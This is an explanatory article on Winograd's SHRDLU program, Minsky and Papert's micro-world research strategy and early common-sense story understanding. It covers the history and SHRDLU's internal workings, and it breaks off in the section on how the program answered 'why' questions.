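# SHRDLU, micro-worlds and Haugeland's critique of toy domains in artificial intelligence

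## What were SHRDLU, the blocks world and micro-worlds?

SHRDLU was a computer program that held a conversation in typed English about a table of toy blocks, and moved the blocks when the user asked. Terry Winograd wrote it between 1968 and 1970 as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The table and its robot arm existed only as a picture on a screen and as facts and procedures in the computer's memory. The name is a meaningless string of letters from the keyboard of the Linotype typesetting machine, which arranged letters roughly by how often English uses them, starting with ETAOIN and then SHRDLU.

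Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted a sample session with his own comments. Early on, the user types "grasp the pyramid". The scene contains three pyramids, and the program replies that it does not understand which one the user means. Two turns later the user asks what the box contains, and the answer mentions a blue pyramid. When the user then types "what is the pyramid supported by?", the program answers "THE BOX." SHRDLU kept a record of the conversation and used it to work out what such phrases referred to, so it could now take "the pyramid" to mean the one just mentioned. In the rest of the session the user asks about earlier moves and the reasons for them, tells the program which blocks he owns, and defines a new word, "steeple", after which the program builds a steeple on request.

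Researchers call a setting like this a *blocks world*, with a few simple solids, such as cubes, wedges and pyramids, on a table. They used it to study vision, learning and planning as well as language. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert ran the laboratory where Winograd worked. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), they listed the blocks world as one of their two main experimental settings, along with the world of children's stories.

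*Micro-world* is a broader term. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a funding request to the US Defense Department's research agency, Minsky and Papert (1970) applied it to any small, highly simplified model of some part of reality. Their example was an engineer who begins work on a mechanical system by pretending that its parts are perfectly rigid and that there is no friction. They wrote that such a model describes "a fairyland", where nearly every statement would be false if made about the real world.

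A *toy domain* is any research setting much simpler than the situations its results are meant to inform. Minsky and Papert used "toy" freely about their own field, to mean puzzles, games and other problems that have little connection to the rest of the world. They said programs already did well on these problems by human standards. But no program came close to a small child on problems that required some understanding of space, time or what people want.

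The child has *common sense*, the everyday knowledge of things, people and purposes that people take for granted when they talk and act. In an example from *Marvin Minsky, “father of artificial intelligence,” dies at 88* (2016), by MIT News, a two-year-old knows that you move a toy on a string by pulling it, not by pushing. Nobody bothers to say such things, so people may not notice for a while that a program lacks them. *1968–1969 Progress Report*, by Minsky and Papert (1969), describes a program written by Eugene Charniak, a graduate student in their laboratory, that solved calculus problems stated in English. It could find how fast two trains were separating when one had left a station heading east and the other south. But it got stuck on a problem in which the foot of a ladder leaning against a house was "moving away" at two feet per second. Any adult pictures the foot sliding outward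 along the ground, but the program had no information about the direction because the problem did not state it.

### Symbolic AI and the first programs for language

SHRDLU belongs to *symbolic AI*, the approach that the MIT laboratory followed. The programmer chooses symbols for the things that matter in a situation, combines them to record facts, and writes rules that derive new facts or actions from the recorded ones. SHRDLU's memory had separate entries recording that the object B1 was a block, that B1 was red, and that B1 supported B2. The program could apply a rule to the last entry to derive that the top of B1 was not clear, and that the hand would have to move B2 before picking up B1. The rules respond only to the pattern of the symbols, so if Winograd had replaced RED with any other string of letters throughout the program, its reasoning would have been the same. In a neural network,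 by contrast, a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes in facts one by one.

The symbolic approach had some striking results by then. In 1964 Thomas Evans wrote a program for a kind of intelligence-test puzzle in which the first figure is to the second as the third is to one of several candidates. The program described each figure in symbols, described how the first had changed into the second, and looked for the candidate that the same change would produce from the third. Minsky and Papert reported that it did about as well as fifteen-year-olds.

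Work on language went less smoothly. In his lectures, Winograd began with machine translation, which made up most work on computers and language for about fifteen years from the early 1950s. The programs looked up each word in a dictionary and then rearranged the results using rules of grammar. To show why this failed, he compared "The fish was bought by the cook" with "The fish was bought by the river". The two sentences have the same surface form, but the cook is the buyer and the river is the place. A translator has to know that rivers do not buy things, which is not in a dictionary or a grammar.

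Researchers then turned to programs that answered questions or kept up a dialogue, where a sensible reply would be some evidence of understanding. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, written at MIT in 1964, solved high-school algebra problems by turning their sentences into equations. It treated a phrase such as "the number of customers Tom gets" as the name of an unknown quantity, so it could not connect that phrase to a later question about how many people buy things from Tom. Bertram Raphael's SIR, also from MIT, stored simple statements about parts and kinds, and could work out from them that a nostril is part of a professor. It accepted only ten or twelve sentence patterns.

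Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from about the same time, impressed people more than SHRDLU did, though it did much less with its input. Playing a psychiatrist, it answered any sentence of the form "I am X" by asking how long the user had been X. If the user mentioned a mother, even a prince's mother, it asked to hear more about the user's family. Winograd took this as a warning that people read their own understanding into a program's replies, so a good reply can come from a special-purpose trick.

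Winograd thought STUDENT and ELIZA had succeeded by restricting the *kind* of understanding they attempted. In the next group of programs, he and a few others instead restricted the *subject*, and tried to cover, within that subject, much more of what people mean by understanding. William Woods's LUNAR, built between 1967 and 1972, answered geologists' questions about rock samples that astronauts had brought back from the moon. SHRDLU answered questions about blocks, but it also carried out commands, accepted new facts and kept track of what had happened so far.

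SHRDLU looked like such a large step because a single program combined a large grammar of English, definitions that tied words to the objects on the table, a reasoning system that made plans, and a memory of the conversation. The user could also check on the screen whether the arm had done the right thing. When Minsky and Papert printed a version of the dialogue in their 1970 proposal, they called the performance "far more advanced, both in syntax and semantics, than its predecessors", which included SIR and ELIZA. They also warned that the program would do worse if the operator changed the subject, and that the sample dialogue used most of the program's words and concepts.

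### Why blocks, and why on a screen

Researchers at MIT were working with blocks before SHRDLU. Their laboratory was trying to build a machine that could look at objects with a camera and handle them with a mechanical arm, and plain solids were the easiest objects to start with. Even these were difficult. Minsky and Papert described one test scene of three cubes, painted dull white, against a dark background under a single lamp. Measurements of brightness across the picture showed the outer edges of the cubes, but also a crack between two of them, the reflection of one cube in the top of another, the edges of shadows and a spot of dirt on a corner. A program had to decide which of these marked the boundary of an object.

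Several people were working on different parts of the problem. Adolfo Guzman had written a program that sorted the regions of a line drawing into separate bodies. Patrick Winston was finishing one that learned what an arch is from examples. Manuel Blum and Arnold Griffith had a program that judged whether a pile of rectangular blocks would stand and proposed an order for building it. The group had a modified industrial arm, which Minsky and Papert thought very clumsy, and a newer hydraulic one with a shoulder, three elbows and a wrist.

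Winograd developed his program alongside this work. Carl Hewitt, another member of the group, was designing a programming language called PLANNER and tried it out on instructions for a robot to pick up and stack cubes. Winograd's job was to translate English sentences of that kind into PLANNER. The 1969 report named instructing a robot and analysing stories for first-graders as the two probable first uses for his system. Winograd worked on the robot, and Charniak went on to work on the stories.

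The robot, however, was simulated. The user typed at a teletype, and the program drew the arm and the blocks on a screen. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, described the knowledge he had given it as what "a simple robot having only a hand and an eye" would need. But SHRDLU had the colour, shape, size and position of every object in memory from the start, so it did not have to find edges or ignore dirt in a camera image. Winograd intended this, because he was studying how people use language about objects and events and had no particular real robot in mind.

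### The people and the dates

Papert supervised Winograd's thesis, and by 1974 Winograd had moved to Stanford University. Minsky (1927–2016), a mathematician and computer scientist, joined MIT in 1958 and helped found its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory the following year. MIT News also credits him with building robotic hands. He received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1969.

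Papert (1928–2016), a South African mathematician, worked in Geneva with the child psychologist Jean Piaget before he arrived at MIT in 1963. According to an obituary from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory's present-day successor, this work changed his view of learning. He later became the laboratory's co-director and thought up Logo, the first programming language for children. Partly because of his influence, the laboratory's reports often use six-year-olds as the standard for a program to meet.

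The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) taught at MIT from 1960 and saw the early work up close. He was interested in Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, European philosophers who started from how people live and act in the world rather than from detached reasoning. His 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared artificial intelligence to alchemy, arguing that early success had hidden that the whole direction was wrong. According to *In Memoriam* (2017), by Harvard's Department of Philosophy, objections from MIT's artificial intelligence researchers helped stall his case for a permanent post there. He eventually got the post, and left for Berkeley in 1968.

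John Haugeland (1945–2010) took a degree in physics and then a doctorate in philosophy at Berkeley, where Dreyfus was teaching. He was already on the faculty at Pittsburgh when he finished the doctorate in 1976, and he moved to Chicago in 1999. He shared Dreyfus's interest in Heidegger, but UChicago News, in *John Haugeland, scholar and former philosophy department chair, 1945-2010* (2010), remembered him as much for his lucid and funny writing. His book on artificial intelligence gave the symbolic approach its lasting nickname, "good old-fashioned AI".

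The main works in the argument over SHRDLU appeared across about fifteen years:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1968–70 | Winograd writes SHRDLU at MIT |
| 1970 | Winograd completes his thesis; Minsky and Papert print the dialogue and define "micro-world" |
| 1971 | MIT issues the thesis as a technical report |
| 1972 | Winograd's book *Understanding Natural Language* appears; so does Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* |
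| 1979 | Dreyfus publishes his essay on micro-worlds, "From Micro-Worlds to Knowledge Representation" |
| 1981 | Haugeland reprints the essay in his anthology *Mind Design* |
| 1985 | Haugeland publishes *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* |

Minsky and Papert held that research on small, simplified worlds was a way to reach general intelligence, because it would show how to represent knowledge and how to use different kinds of it together. Dreyfus and Haugeland replied that such worlds leave out common sense, and that common sense is what makes understanding hard.

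## Why did Minsky and Papert want to start from micro-worlds?

In their 1970 proposal, Minsky and Papert wrote that programming a computer to solve a hard technical problem had become almost routine, provided the programmer could put the necessary knowledge in a fairly restricted form. Their examples included Stanford's DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules, and MIT's MATHLAB, a system for applied mathematicians. But each program did one kind of thing, and a small change in the problem usually meant rebuilding the program. Minsky and Papert wanted programs that could cope with such changes. They thought the most direct way to get them was to study how a single system could use many kinds of knowledge, and micro-worlds would provide that knowledge in pieces small enough to work out.

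### Power and knowledge

Many of their colleagues were working on *theorem provers* instead. A theorem prover starts from a list of statements in formal logic and searches for a chain of valid steps to a further statement. The list might contain the axioms of a branch of algebra, or everyday facts, such as that the pencil is at the desk and the desk is in the house. Minsky and Papert thought these programs did a presentable job when the list was short and carefully chosen, but that with a longer or less tidy list, the program "grinds to an exponential stop".

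Minsky and Papert wanted to start from micro-worlds because the number of chains of steps a program could try grows quickly with the number of steps it can choose from at each point. With 10 possible steps at each point, there are 100,000 different chains of five steps. With 100, there are ten billion, and almost all of them are useless.

Minsky and Papert described two strategies for artificial intelligence. The POWER strategy is to find faster or parallel computers, better search methods, or better general rules of inference, all meant to help with any subject. The KNOWLEDGE strategy is to find better ways to express and use particular facts, models, analogies and plans. On this view, a very good scientist may have much the same general methods of thought as anyone else, but much better organised knowledge.

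Minsky and Papert gave the example of a mathematician who has to find the volume of an oddly shaped object. She might cut it into familiar shapes, or fit a familiar shape tightly around it and work out the difference. The finished proof contains the calculation but not the advice to try cutting the object up, which is how she found the proof. In the Progress Report of 1971, they complained that theorem provers made it hard to use this kind of advice, or to use whatever lets a person understand a proof well enough to apply it elsewhere.

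In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, Minsky and Papert (1971) gave the example that if a car is near a garage and the garage is near a house, then the car is near the house. As a general rule of logic, this leads to absurdity, because 1 is near 1.001, 1.001 is near 1.002, and after 99,000 such steps 1 is near 100. People avoid this by not using the rule too many times in a row. Minsky and Papert wanted to give a program the same advice, perhaps to stop after four steps unless it had some reason to continue. They argued that ordinary logic cannot express this advice because it is about the process of deduction, not about cars or garages.

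A logician could fix this case by putting the limit in the program that applies the rules, or by including a distance in the definition of "near". But somebody first has to notice that the rule goes wrong and work out why, and a faster theorem prover would not help with that.

Minsky and Papert admitted that nobody held either position in the extreme, and that the contrast was a "caricature" of some trade-off they could not yet describe. An intelligent person also has procedures for acquiring and organising more knowledge, and they doubted that procedures and knowledge were really separable. They complained that dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, were improving deduction, while hardly anyone was working out what a program would need to know. They thought the field had already taken a wrong direction once, in the 1960s, with the perceptron, an early kind of neural network.

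This is a good argument for paying attention to knowledge, but it doesn't explain how a program should get that knowledge or why anyone should look for it in small artificial worlds. Minsky and Papert drew their answer from engineering.

### The engineer's false models

The engineer in the 1970 proposal, who treats his machine as rigid and frictionless, also assumes Hooke's law, by which a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it has stretched. He solves his equations and finds that at one frequency the machine offers infinite resistance to any disturbance. This is absurd, but he knows from experience that such a result means the real machine has a resonance near that frequency.

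So he makes a new model that includes friction and terms for how the parts affect one another, and studies it only near the interesting frequency. It gives two finite resonances close together. He knows the model is probably inaccurate at frequencies far from there, because it still treats the parts as rigid, but he has reason to think this does no harm in the range he is studying. If he needs more detail, he can change models again.

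A weight on a spring shows the same move with less algebra. Here the absurd quantity is the size of the motion, where Minsky and Papert's engineer found infinite resistance to it. Let the weight have mass $m$ and the spring stiffness $k$, and push the weight back and forth with a force of strength $F_0$ at frequency $\omega$. Without friction, its displacement $x$ obeys

$$m\ddot{x} + kx = F_0\cos\omega t,$$

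where $\ddot{x}$ is the acceleration. To find a steady swing at the driving frequency, put $x = A\cos\omega t$ into the equation. This gives

$$A = \frac{F_0}{k - m\omega^2}.$$

The bottom of the fraction is zero when $\omega$ equals $\omega_0 = \sqrt{k/m}$. This is the weight's natural frequency, the rate at which it would bob if you pulled it once and let go. As the driving frequency approaches $\omega_0$, the swing grows without limit, which no real spring can do.

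The engineer now adds friction, in the form of a force $c\dot{x}$ proportional to the speed:

$$m\ddot{x} + c\dot{x} + kx = F_0\cos\omega t, \qquad A = \frac{F_0}{\sqrt{(k - m\omega^2)^2 + (c\omega)^2}}.$$

At the natural frequency the first term under the root vanishes but the second does not, so the swing is $F_0/(c\,\omega_0)$, which is finite. For a weight of 1 kg, a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a push of 1 newton and a friction constant of 1 newton-second per metre, the natural frequency is 10 radians per second, and the two models give these results:

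| Driving frequency (radians per second) | Swing without friction | Swing with friction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.33 cm | 1.33 cm |
| 9 | 5.3 cm | 4.8 cm |
| 10 | infinite | 10 cm |
| 20 | 0.33 cm | 0.33 cm |

The frictionless model is almost exactly right at 5 and at 20. It is extremely wrong at 10, but it still puts the peak in nearly the right place, since the largest swing with friction comes at about 9.97.

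In the Progress Report, Minsky and Papert treated the engineer's models as named plans. He begins with ULTRASIMPLE, which leaves out friction, then moves to LINEAR, which includes some, and may then try NONLINEAR or another plan that seems suitable. Besides knowing how to carry out each plan, he needs to know what it means when ULTRASIMPLE gives an infinite answer and which plan to try next. Minsky and Papert thought a program would also need this knowledge about its own models.

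A theorem prover has no good way to use a statement from such a "fairyland", for example that the parts move without friction. If its list also contains a fact about the friction in the actual machine, the two statements contradict, and in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. The engineer keeps the false statement and makes good use of it. Minsky and Papert wrote that, while one is still looking for an answer, the distinction between true and false matters less than the "fruitful/sterile" distinction.

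They hoped to get the same behaviour from a program that looked at blocks. Guzman's program for separating the bodies in a drawing often failed on pictures of walls, where many blocks repeat in a regular pattern. Minsky and Papert preferred to have the program report repetition as the reason for its failure rather than improve it until it handled walls. A controlling program could then pass the picture to another program, such as Winston's, which already handled many repeated patterns.

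The engineer, however, has two advantages. His model's error is obvious because nobody believes in an infinite resistance. If the model had left out something important but given a believable answer, he would have had no warning. He also knows what to add because he already has a theory that includes friction, whereas researchers who wanted to understand common sense had no such theory.

### Two meanings of "micro-world"

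For an engineer, a micro-world is a model of some real thing. The engineer knows that the model is false and corrects or replaces it when it fails. But Minsky and Papert also used the word for a closed domain in which a program does all its work. SHRDLU's table of blocks was the first such domain that anybody had worked out in detail.

Minsky and Papert's (1972) *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* moves from one meaning to the other within about two pages. They define "micro-world" at the end of the engineer's story. In the next part, they hope to have collections of knowledge for several micro-worlds and to learn how to "knit them together". They then propose to build small models of real situations, each a "small but complete" problem-solving system, and introduce the blocks as one such micro-world. In the pages on SHRDLU, which they adapted largely from Winograd's thesis, a micro-world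 is something for a program to talk about.

SHRDLU's blocks world uses a simplified rule for support that is sometimes wrong. Under this rule, an object rests on whatever lies directly below its centre of gravity, so it can have only one support. If a plank lies across two blocks with its centre of gravity over the gap between them, the rule implies that nothing holds it up. Minsky and Papert called the rule "an extreme simplification" for this reason.

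If the rule were part of a model of real blocks, a robot could find the mistake by watching a plank stay where it was. SHRDLU had only its simulated table, where the rule defined how support worked. No result could turn out absurd as the engineer's did, because SHRDLU had nothing outside the program to compare it with, so someone who knew about real bridges had to notice the problem.

The two meanings also need different assumptions. The engineer relies on *idealisation*, deliberately leaving out or falsifying some features of a situation to make it easier to study. His success shows that this can work. A plan to build general intelligence out of closed domains also relies on *decomposability*, the assumption that one can divide everyday knowledge into separate domains, master them one by one and then join them. The engineer's story is no evidence for this, because he never joins his models.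 He replaces ULTRASIMPLE with LINEAR.

Minsky and Papert had a separate argument for working on narrow problems. They thought that researchers in a new science should begin by understanding a few particular problems very thoroughly, because this is how they discover the important difficulties. Otherwise they risk spending years on fruitless generalities. This is sensible advice, and researchers could follow it without believing that their solutions could ever be combined.

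### How the pieces were to fit together

The October 1971 proposal has the most detailed account of how to join micro-worlds together. By then Minsky and Papert described micro-worlds as "suborganizations of knowledge", or packages of facts and procedures that belong together. They compared two ways of making SHRDLU's package part of something larger.

One option Minsky and Papert considered was to extend SHRDLU's micro-world a little at a time. New kinds of objects would be easy to add. A new spatial relation such as "next to" would be harder, because it would need its own procedures, and the old and new procedures would need information about when to call each other. The definitions of some English words would also have to change. Bridges and arches would be harder still, because all of SHRDLU's building procedures, and the form in which it stored facts, assumed that an object had a single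 support. Minsky and Papert did not know how difficult it would be to change this.

The other way was to leave the blocks world as it was and connect it to a second micro-world. Minsky and Papert's example was a package of knowledge about what block structures are for. Boxes store things one does not expect to need soon, towers are for making high structures, and pyramids are not for anything. A program could use this package to choose a structure for some purpose, then use the blocks world to find out how to build it. They expected this not to be excessively hard, but added, "Even this has not yet been done". They still saw "no plausible alternative" to organising knowledge in packages.

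The example is an easy case for decomposability because the two packages have so little to do with each other. One picks a structure and the other builds it. The plan would work less well for a subject in which every package affects every other.

Minsky and Papert were still confident two years later. In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (1973), they guessed that intelligence has many subsystems, but fewer than an Apollo moon mission. They proposed to test this with a demonstration that combined language, vision and action. A person would tell a robot in ordinary English that the third diode in the row on the left of a circuit board was probably defective, and ask it to check the part and replace it if necessary. The robot would have no diagram of the board. They wrote that they would be surprised if this or any of their other milestones took as much as three years.

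### The fox, the crow and Janet's lollipop

A world of blocks contains no one who lies, wants things or tries to outwit others, so the laboratory used stories for young children to study knowledge about people. The 1970 proposal drew on Charniak's work on these stories.

In a familiar fable, a crow sits in a tree with a piece of meat. A fox tells the crow that it has a lovely voice and asks it to sing, and when the crow opens its beak, the fox gets the meat. A child who has understood the story can say whether the fox really thought the crow had a lovely voice. Winograd studied how English sentences carry meaning, but Minsky and Papert pointed out that English is not what keeps a program from answering this question. Rewriting the fable in the simplest sentences possible, beginning with "CROW ON TREE" and "CROW HAS MEAT", brings a program no closer to the answer, even though reaching it takes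 no unusual feat of logic.

The program lacks information about flattery. Minsky and Papert imagined a "micro-theory" of it, with facts and procedures about when to expect flattery, what forms it takes and what results from it. This would be of little use to a program with no information about purposes, or one built on the assumption that people speak only to convey facts. The program would also need some facts about crows and foxes. It would miss the point if its data described crows as beautiful singers, or foxes as animals that hate meat but might eat some to please a crow.

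In their longest example, Janet tells Bill, "That isn't a very good ball you have", and offers to trade him her lollipop for it. They go through four things a program might do with her remark.

The program could accept Janet's remark that the ball is not very good, but the ball is a nice one, so the program would record something false. It could attach a probability to the remark, but Minsky and Papert thought this would get nowhere because a probability would not explain why she said it. It could also record only that Janet *thinks* the ball is not very good. They called this a step in the right direction but "still dead wrong", because Janet wants the ball and does not believe what she said about it.

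The fourth possibility is to recognise that Janet is bargaining. She criticises the ball so that Bill will value it less and be more willing to give it up. This fails in the story, and an experienced reader suspects that Bill has seen through her. To make the same inference, a program would need a model of bargaining and a simpler copy of that model inside its model of Bill. It would also have to allow that Bill could be fooled.

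The proposal sketches how a program might do some of this. A *demon* was a piece of program that would wait in the background until a certain kind of event triggered it. One demon would detect statements in a story that contradicted normal knowledge. It would then check whether the speaker might be flattering someone, bargaining, or ignorant of the facts. If one of these seemed plausible, the program would draw conclusions about the speaker's motives instead of from the literal statement. Minsky and Papert admitted that they had described demons "wishfully", and that the version of PLANNER then running could detect only simple patterns of symbols. They also called it "a nontrivial problem" to know when bargaining is a plausible explanation.

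Minsky and Papert named bargaining as a hard case in the same document where they printed SHRDLU's dialogue. Haugeland later built an objection to SHRDLU around an offer to trade. Minsky and Papert would have agreed that a program cannot understand such an offer from general principles alone, because it needs a lot of specific information about how people, especially children, behave. Unlike him, they expected that people could write this information down.

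### "It is only large"

Minsky and Papert began to list what a program would need for just a little of Janet's story. The list has fifteen headings, some as broad as time, space, people and thoughts. Talking includes explaining, asking, persuading and pretending, and social relations include giving, buying, begging and stealing. Other headings cover owning, liking, playing, emotions and places. Under eating, they ask how one compares the value of a food with the value of a toy. They filled in one entry, for "angry", with causes such as insult and frustration, results such as a loud voice and revenge, and a final "Etc."

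Minsky and Papert wrote that the list seems endless at first, but that "it is not endless. It is only large". They expected that after a while new concepts would become harder to think of and seem less necessary. They were convinced that a powerful intelligence could find its way around the real world with the equivalent of "less than a million statements".

They gave no calculation for this number. If it was right, the job was big but possible. At five minutes a statement, one person working 2,000 hours a year would finish a million in about forty years, and a team of twenty in about two. Before starting, they wanted convincing prototypes to choose from, and they planned to use micro-worlds to find them.

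But the number of statements may be a poor measure of the work, because it leaves out the connections between different kinds of knowledge, which may be most of the work. To add "next to" to the blocks world, a programmer also had to change how older parts of the program used the new relation. Fifteen headings make 105 pairs, and Janet's offer already connects owning, eating, liking, talking and intention.

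A year later, in the Progress Report, Minsky and Papert sounded less sure about the size of common sense and did not repeat the estimate. They wrote that one could fill a small book with what a person needs to know to get to the airport or change a tyre, and that "Each new problem area fills a new catalogue". They still expected that new problems would eventually need only a few additional facts, but said they had no right to expect this before a program had the breadth of knowledge a child acquires in elementary school.

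Charniak had a program running by October 1971. Minsky and Papert reported how it handled a story in which Jack has a box of paints and Janet has only pencils. Janet says to herself that she wants the paints. Jack paints a red airplane, and she tells him, "Those paints make your airplane look funny". When asked why Janet said the paints were bad, the program answered that she wanted them. To give this answer, it had to take "funny" as a criticism, apply the criticism of the picture to the paints, and use the fact that people may criticize something to get it from its owner.

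The program succeeded with the kind of remark that had seemed so difficult a year earlier, though the story made the task easier in two ways. Somebody had put the story into a special format, so the program did not have to read English. The story also states outright that Janet wants the paints, so the program did not have to guess her wish, only connect it with her remark. Charniak (1972), in *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*, used a similar example to introduce a model that raises and answers questions about a story as it goes along, by relating the story to real-world knowledge.

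His later work gives some idea of what it took to write such knowledge down. Minsky and Papert described a story in which Penny and Janet are shopping for Jack's birthday. Janet decides on a top, but Penny tells her not to buy it because Jack has a top and "will make you take it back". A reader sees at once that "it" is the new top, not the one Jack already owns. Charniak had suggested a rule for this in his thesis. If a person might not like a present, the program should watch for someone returning it to the shop and take the dislike as the reason.

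Then Charniak changed the story so that Penny says only that Jack will make Janet take the top back. A reader still understands that Jack would not want it, but nothing earlier in the story suggests this, so the rule does not apply. Charniak changed the condition from a present that the person might not like to one that the person might get. He found that he could keep making up variations and, for each one, arrange the story so that the original rule did not apply.

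One can read this as support for Minsky and Papert, because the new rule covers both stories, and one better rule takes less work than two. But even for this single rule about returning presents, Charniak was still looking for a version that would cover all his variations. He later worked with a narrower subject. According to *Web-STAR* (2018), a paper on a more recent story-understanding system, his 1977 program, Ms Malaprop, answered questions about a simple story using common-sense knowledge of one everyday activity, painting.

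## How did SHRDLU turn English sentences into actions?

SHRDLU translated each typed English sentence into a short program and then ran it. The program might move the arm, search the memory for an answer or store a new fact. Charniak's program, by contrast, worked on stories that somebody had already put into a special format.

Winograd divided the work among three sets of programs. A *parser* worked out the grammatical structure of the sentence, using an English grammar he had written in PROGRAMMAR, a programming language he designed. *Semantic routines* connected the words and phrases to the objects on the table. A *deductive system* looked up facts, drew conclusions and made plans. It ran on Micro-Planner, a partial version of Hewitt's PLANNER that Winograd built with Charniak and Gerald Sussman. A simpler set of programs composed the replies.

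*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* gives SHRDLU's size as about 100K of storage on a PDP-10 computer, a little under half a megabyte. The system took 10 or 15 seconds on average to respond to a sentence. Winograd's thesis gives an earlier count of storage for a version with a 200-word vocabulary. The grammar and semantic routines took up 22,500 of the computer's memory cells, the dictionary and the procedures for handling blocks took up 16,500, and the scene itself took up only 2,500. Most of the rest went to the interpreters that ran the programs.

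The three parts called one another while the parser was still working through the sentence. If the words in a phrase did not go together, or nothing on the table matched the phrase, the parser tried another way of grouping the words.

### The scene in memory

The program stored the scene as a list of facts. In the published dialogue, the scene started with five blocks, three pyramids and a box on a table. Each fact began with the name of a relation, followed by the things it related, so (SUPPORT B1 B2) meant that B1, a small red cube, supported B2, a green pyramid.

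Each object also had a position. The fact (AT B1 (LOCATION 100 100 0)) gave the coordinates of the cube's front lower left corner, on a scale from 0 to 1,200 in each direction. Objects could not rotate, so an object's corner and three dimensions fixed the exact space it filled. The hand picked things up like a magnet. It moved to the centre of an object's top surface and switched on, and the object then moved with it.

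The list of facts was complete from the start, and the program could keep it complete because only the arm changed anything. When the arm moved B2 from cube B1 to the table, a procedure deleted (SUPPORT B1 B2), recorded that the table now supported B2, and marked the top of B1 as clear. The other facts stayed the same.

Keeping track of the scene was much easier for SHRDLU than for a theorem prover of the time. Winograd explained that a theorem prover treats its facts as permanent, so each fact about a changing scene needs a label for the time at which it holds. After one block moves, the theorem prover may need a long chain of deductions to show that an untouched block is still in place. SHRDLU could skip these deductions because nothing else could move a block while it was planning.

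Winograd also had to decide which facts the program should store and which it should work out when needed. It stored which objects supported which, because the building procedures used this constantly. It worked out whether one object was behind another from their coordinates, and only when a question required it. Winograd illustrated the choice with a program that is told somebody likes poetry. It may be worth recording at once that this is a human being, since later reasoning will often depend on it. It would be silly to record that the person has a spleen, because there are a great many equally important facts like that. The blocks world had so few relations that Winograd could make this choice for each one by hand.

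### A phrase as a program

SHRDLU's treatment of meaning is an example of *procedural representation*, which means storing what a word or fact means as a small program that the computer can run, instead of as a static statement. For the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid", the program consisted of five goals:

| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| (IS ?X1 BLOCK) | Some object, X1, is a block |
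| (COLOR-OF ?X1 RED) | X1 is red |
| (EQUIDIMENSIONAL ?X1) | X1 is as wide and as long as it is high |
| (IS ?X2 PYRAMID) | Some object, X2, is a pyramid |
| (SUPPORT ?X1 ?X2) | X1 supports X2 |

Micro-Planner worked down the list of goals. When it reached a new variable, such as X1, it picked an object that satisfied the goal. If a later goal failed, it went back to its most recent choice and picked something else, a method called *backtracking*.

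Suppose Micro-Planner first picks B10, the blue block. The second goal fails, so it goes back and tries B6, a large red block. B6 is the right colour but not a cube, so the third goal fails. It then tries B1, which satisfies the first three goals. For X2, it picks B5, a red pyramid standing on a green cube. The last goal fails because the memory does not contain (SUPPORT B1 B5). The most recent choice was the pyramid, so Micro-Planner keeps B1 and tries another pyramid. With B2, all five goals succeed.

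SHRDLU could use the same five goals in a command to move the cube or in a question about it. The goals could also test a single object if another part of the program had already set X1. For "three pyramids", the semantic routines replaced the last two goals with an instruction to find three objects that satisfied them. The routines translated "every pyramid" as a double negative, so that a cube supports every pyramid if there is no pyramid that it does not support.

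This translation relied on the program's complete knowledge of the scene. For the robot, as Winograd put it, "every" meant "every one I know about". Its memory included all three pyramids on the table, so if a search of that memory found no exception, there was none. If the list had been incomplete, the search could have missed an exception.

The order of the goals can also matter. Winograd pointed out that to find "a man in this room", it is better to look around the room for a man than to go through all the men in the world, checking whether each is there. He therefore gave every relation a priority, which the semantic routines used to order the goals. This made little difference on SHRDLU's table, where five blocks and three pyramids make only fifteen pairs, so even a badly ordered search would end quickly.

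### From a command to a movement

The procedures for actions also worked by setting up goals. Winograd traced what happens if the program has to grasp B1 while the hand is holding B2. The GRASP procedure first checks that B1 is something the hand can pick up. It then checks whether the hand already holds B1, and finds that it holds B2 instead. GRASP therefore sets up the goal of getting rid of B2, which leads to further goals.

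A program's *goal stack* is the list of goals it is pursuing, each of which it has set up in order to achieve the one above. At its deepest point in this example, the stack has five goals:

| Goal | What it is for |
|---|---|
| (GRASP B1) | The original goal |
| (GET-RID-OF B2) | Emptying the hand |
| (PUTON B2 TABLE1) | Putting B2 on the table, the first place the program tries |
| (PUT B2 (453 201 0)) | Putting B2 in a particular free space |
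| (MOVEHAND (553 301 100)) | Moving the hand to where it has to be to put B2 there |

Between the fourth line and the fifth, the program converts the target position of B2's corner, (453 201 0), into a position for the hand, which holds B2 by the centre of its top. It adds half of B2's width, half its length and all of its height. The numbers fit an object 200 units wide, 200 long and 100 high. The program could do this because it had the exact dimensions of every object. It found the free space in the same way, by comparing coordinates.

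Once the hand has let go of B2, GRASP moves on to its next goal, clearing the top of B1. If something is on B1, the program has to get rid of that too. This again leads to PUTON and PUT, but the hand is now empty, so PUT has to call GRASP to pick the object up. GRASP can run inside GRASP in this way because each call keeps track of its own object. When the inner call finishes, the outer one continues.

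At the start of the dialogue, the user types "pick up a big red block" while a green block is standing on the red one. SHRDLU finds a space for the green block and moves it there before picking up the red one, although the user never mentioned the green block.

The program did all of this planning before the arm moved. Winograd explained that a goal such as MOVEHAND only added a step to the plan, and that backtracking removed the step if it led to a failure later. For example, if the program planned to put a block on the table and the block then got in the way, the failure passed back to GET-RID-OF, which tried another place. The program sent the finished plan to the display as a series of basic commands to move the hand, grip or let go.

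SHRDLU's simulated arm always did exactly what the plan specified, so the program never had to check the result or make a new plan halfway through. A real arm might knock something over on the way or fail to grip an object.

### How the program answered "why?" and "how?"

As it worked, the program saved its larger goals as *events*. Each event had a start time, an end time and a reason. The times came from a clock that advanced by one whenever something moved. An event's reason was the nearest saved goal above it in the stack of goals. If the goal had come straight from the user, the reason was a symbol that meant "because you asked me to".

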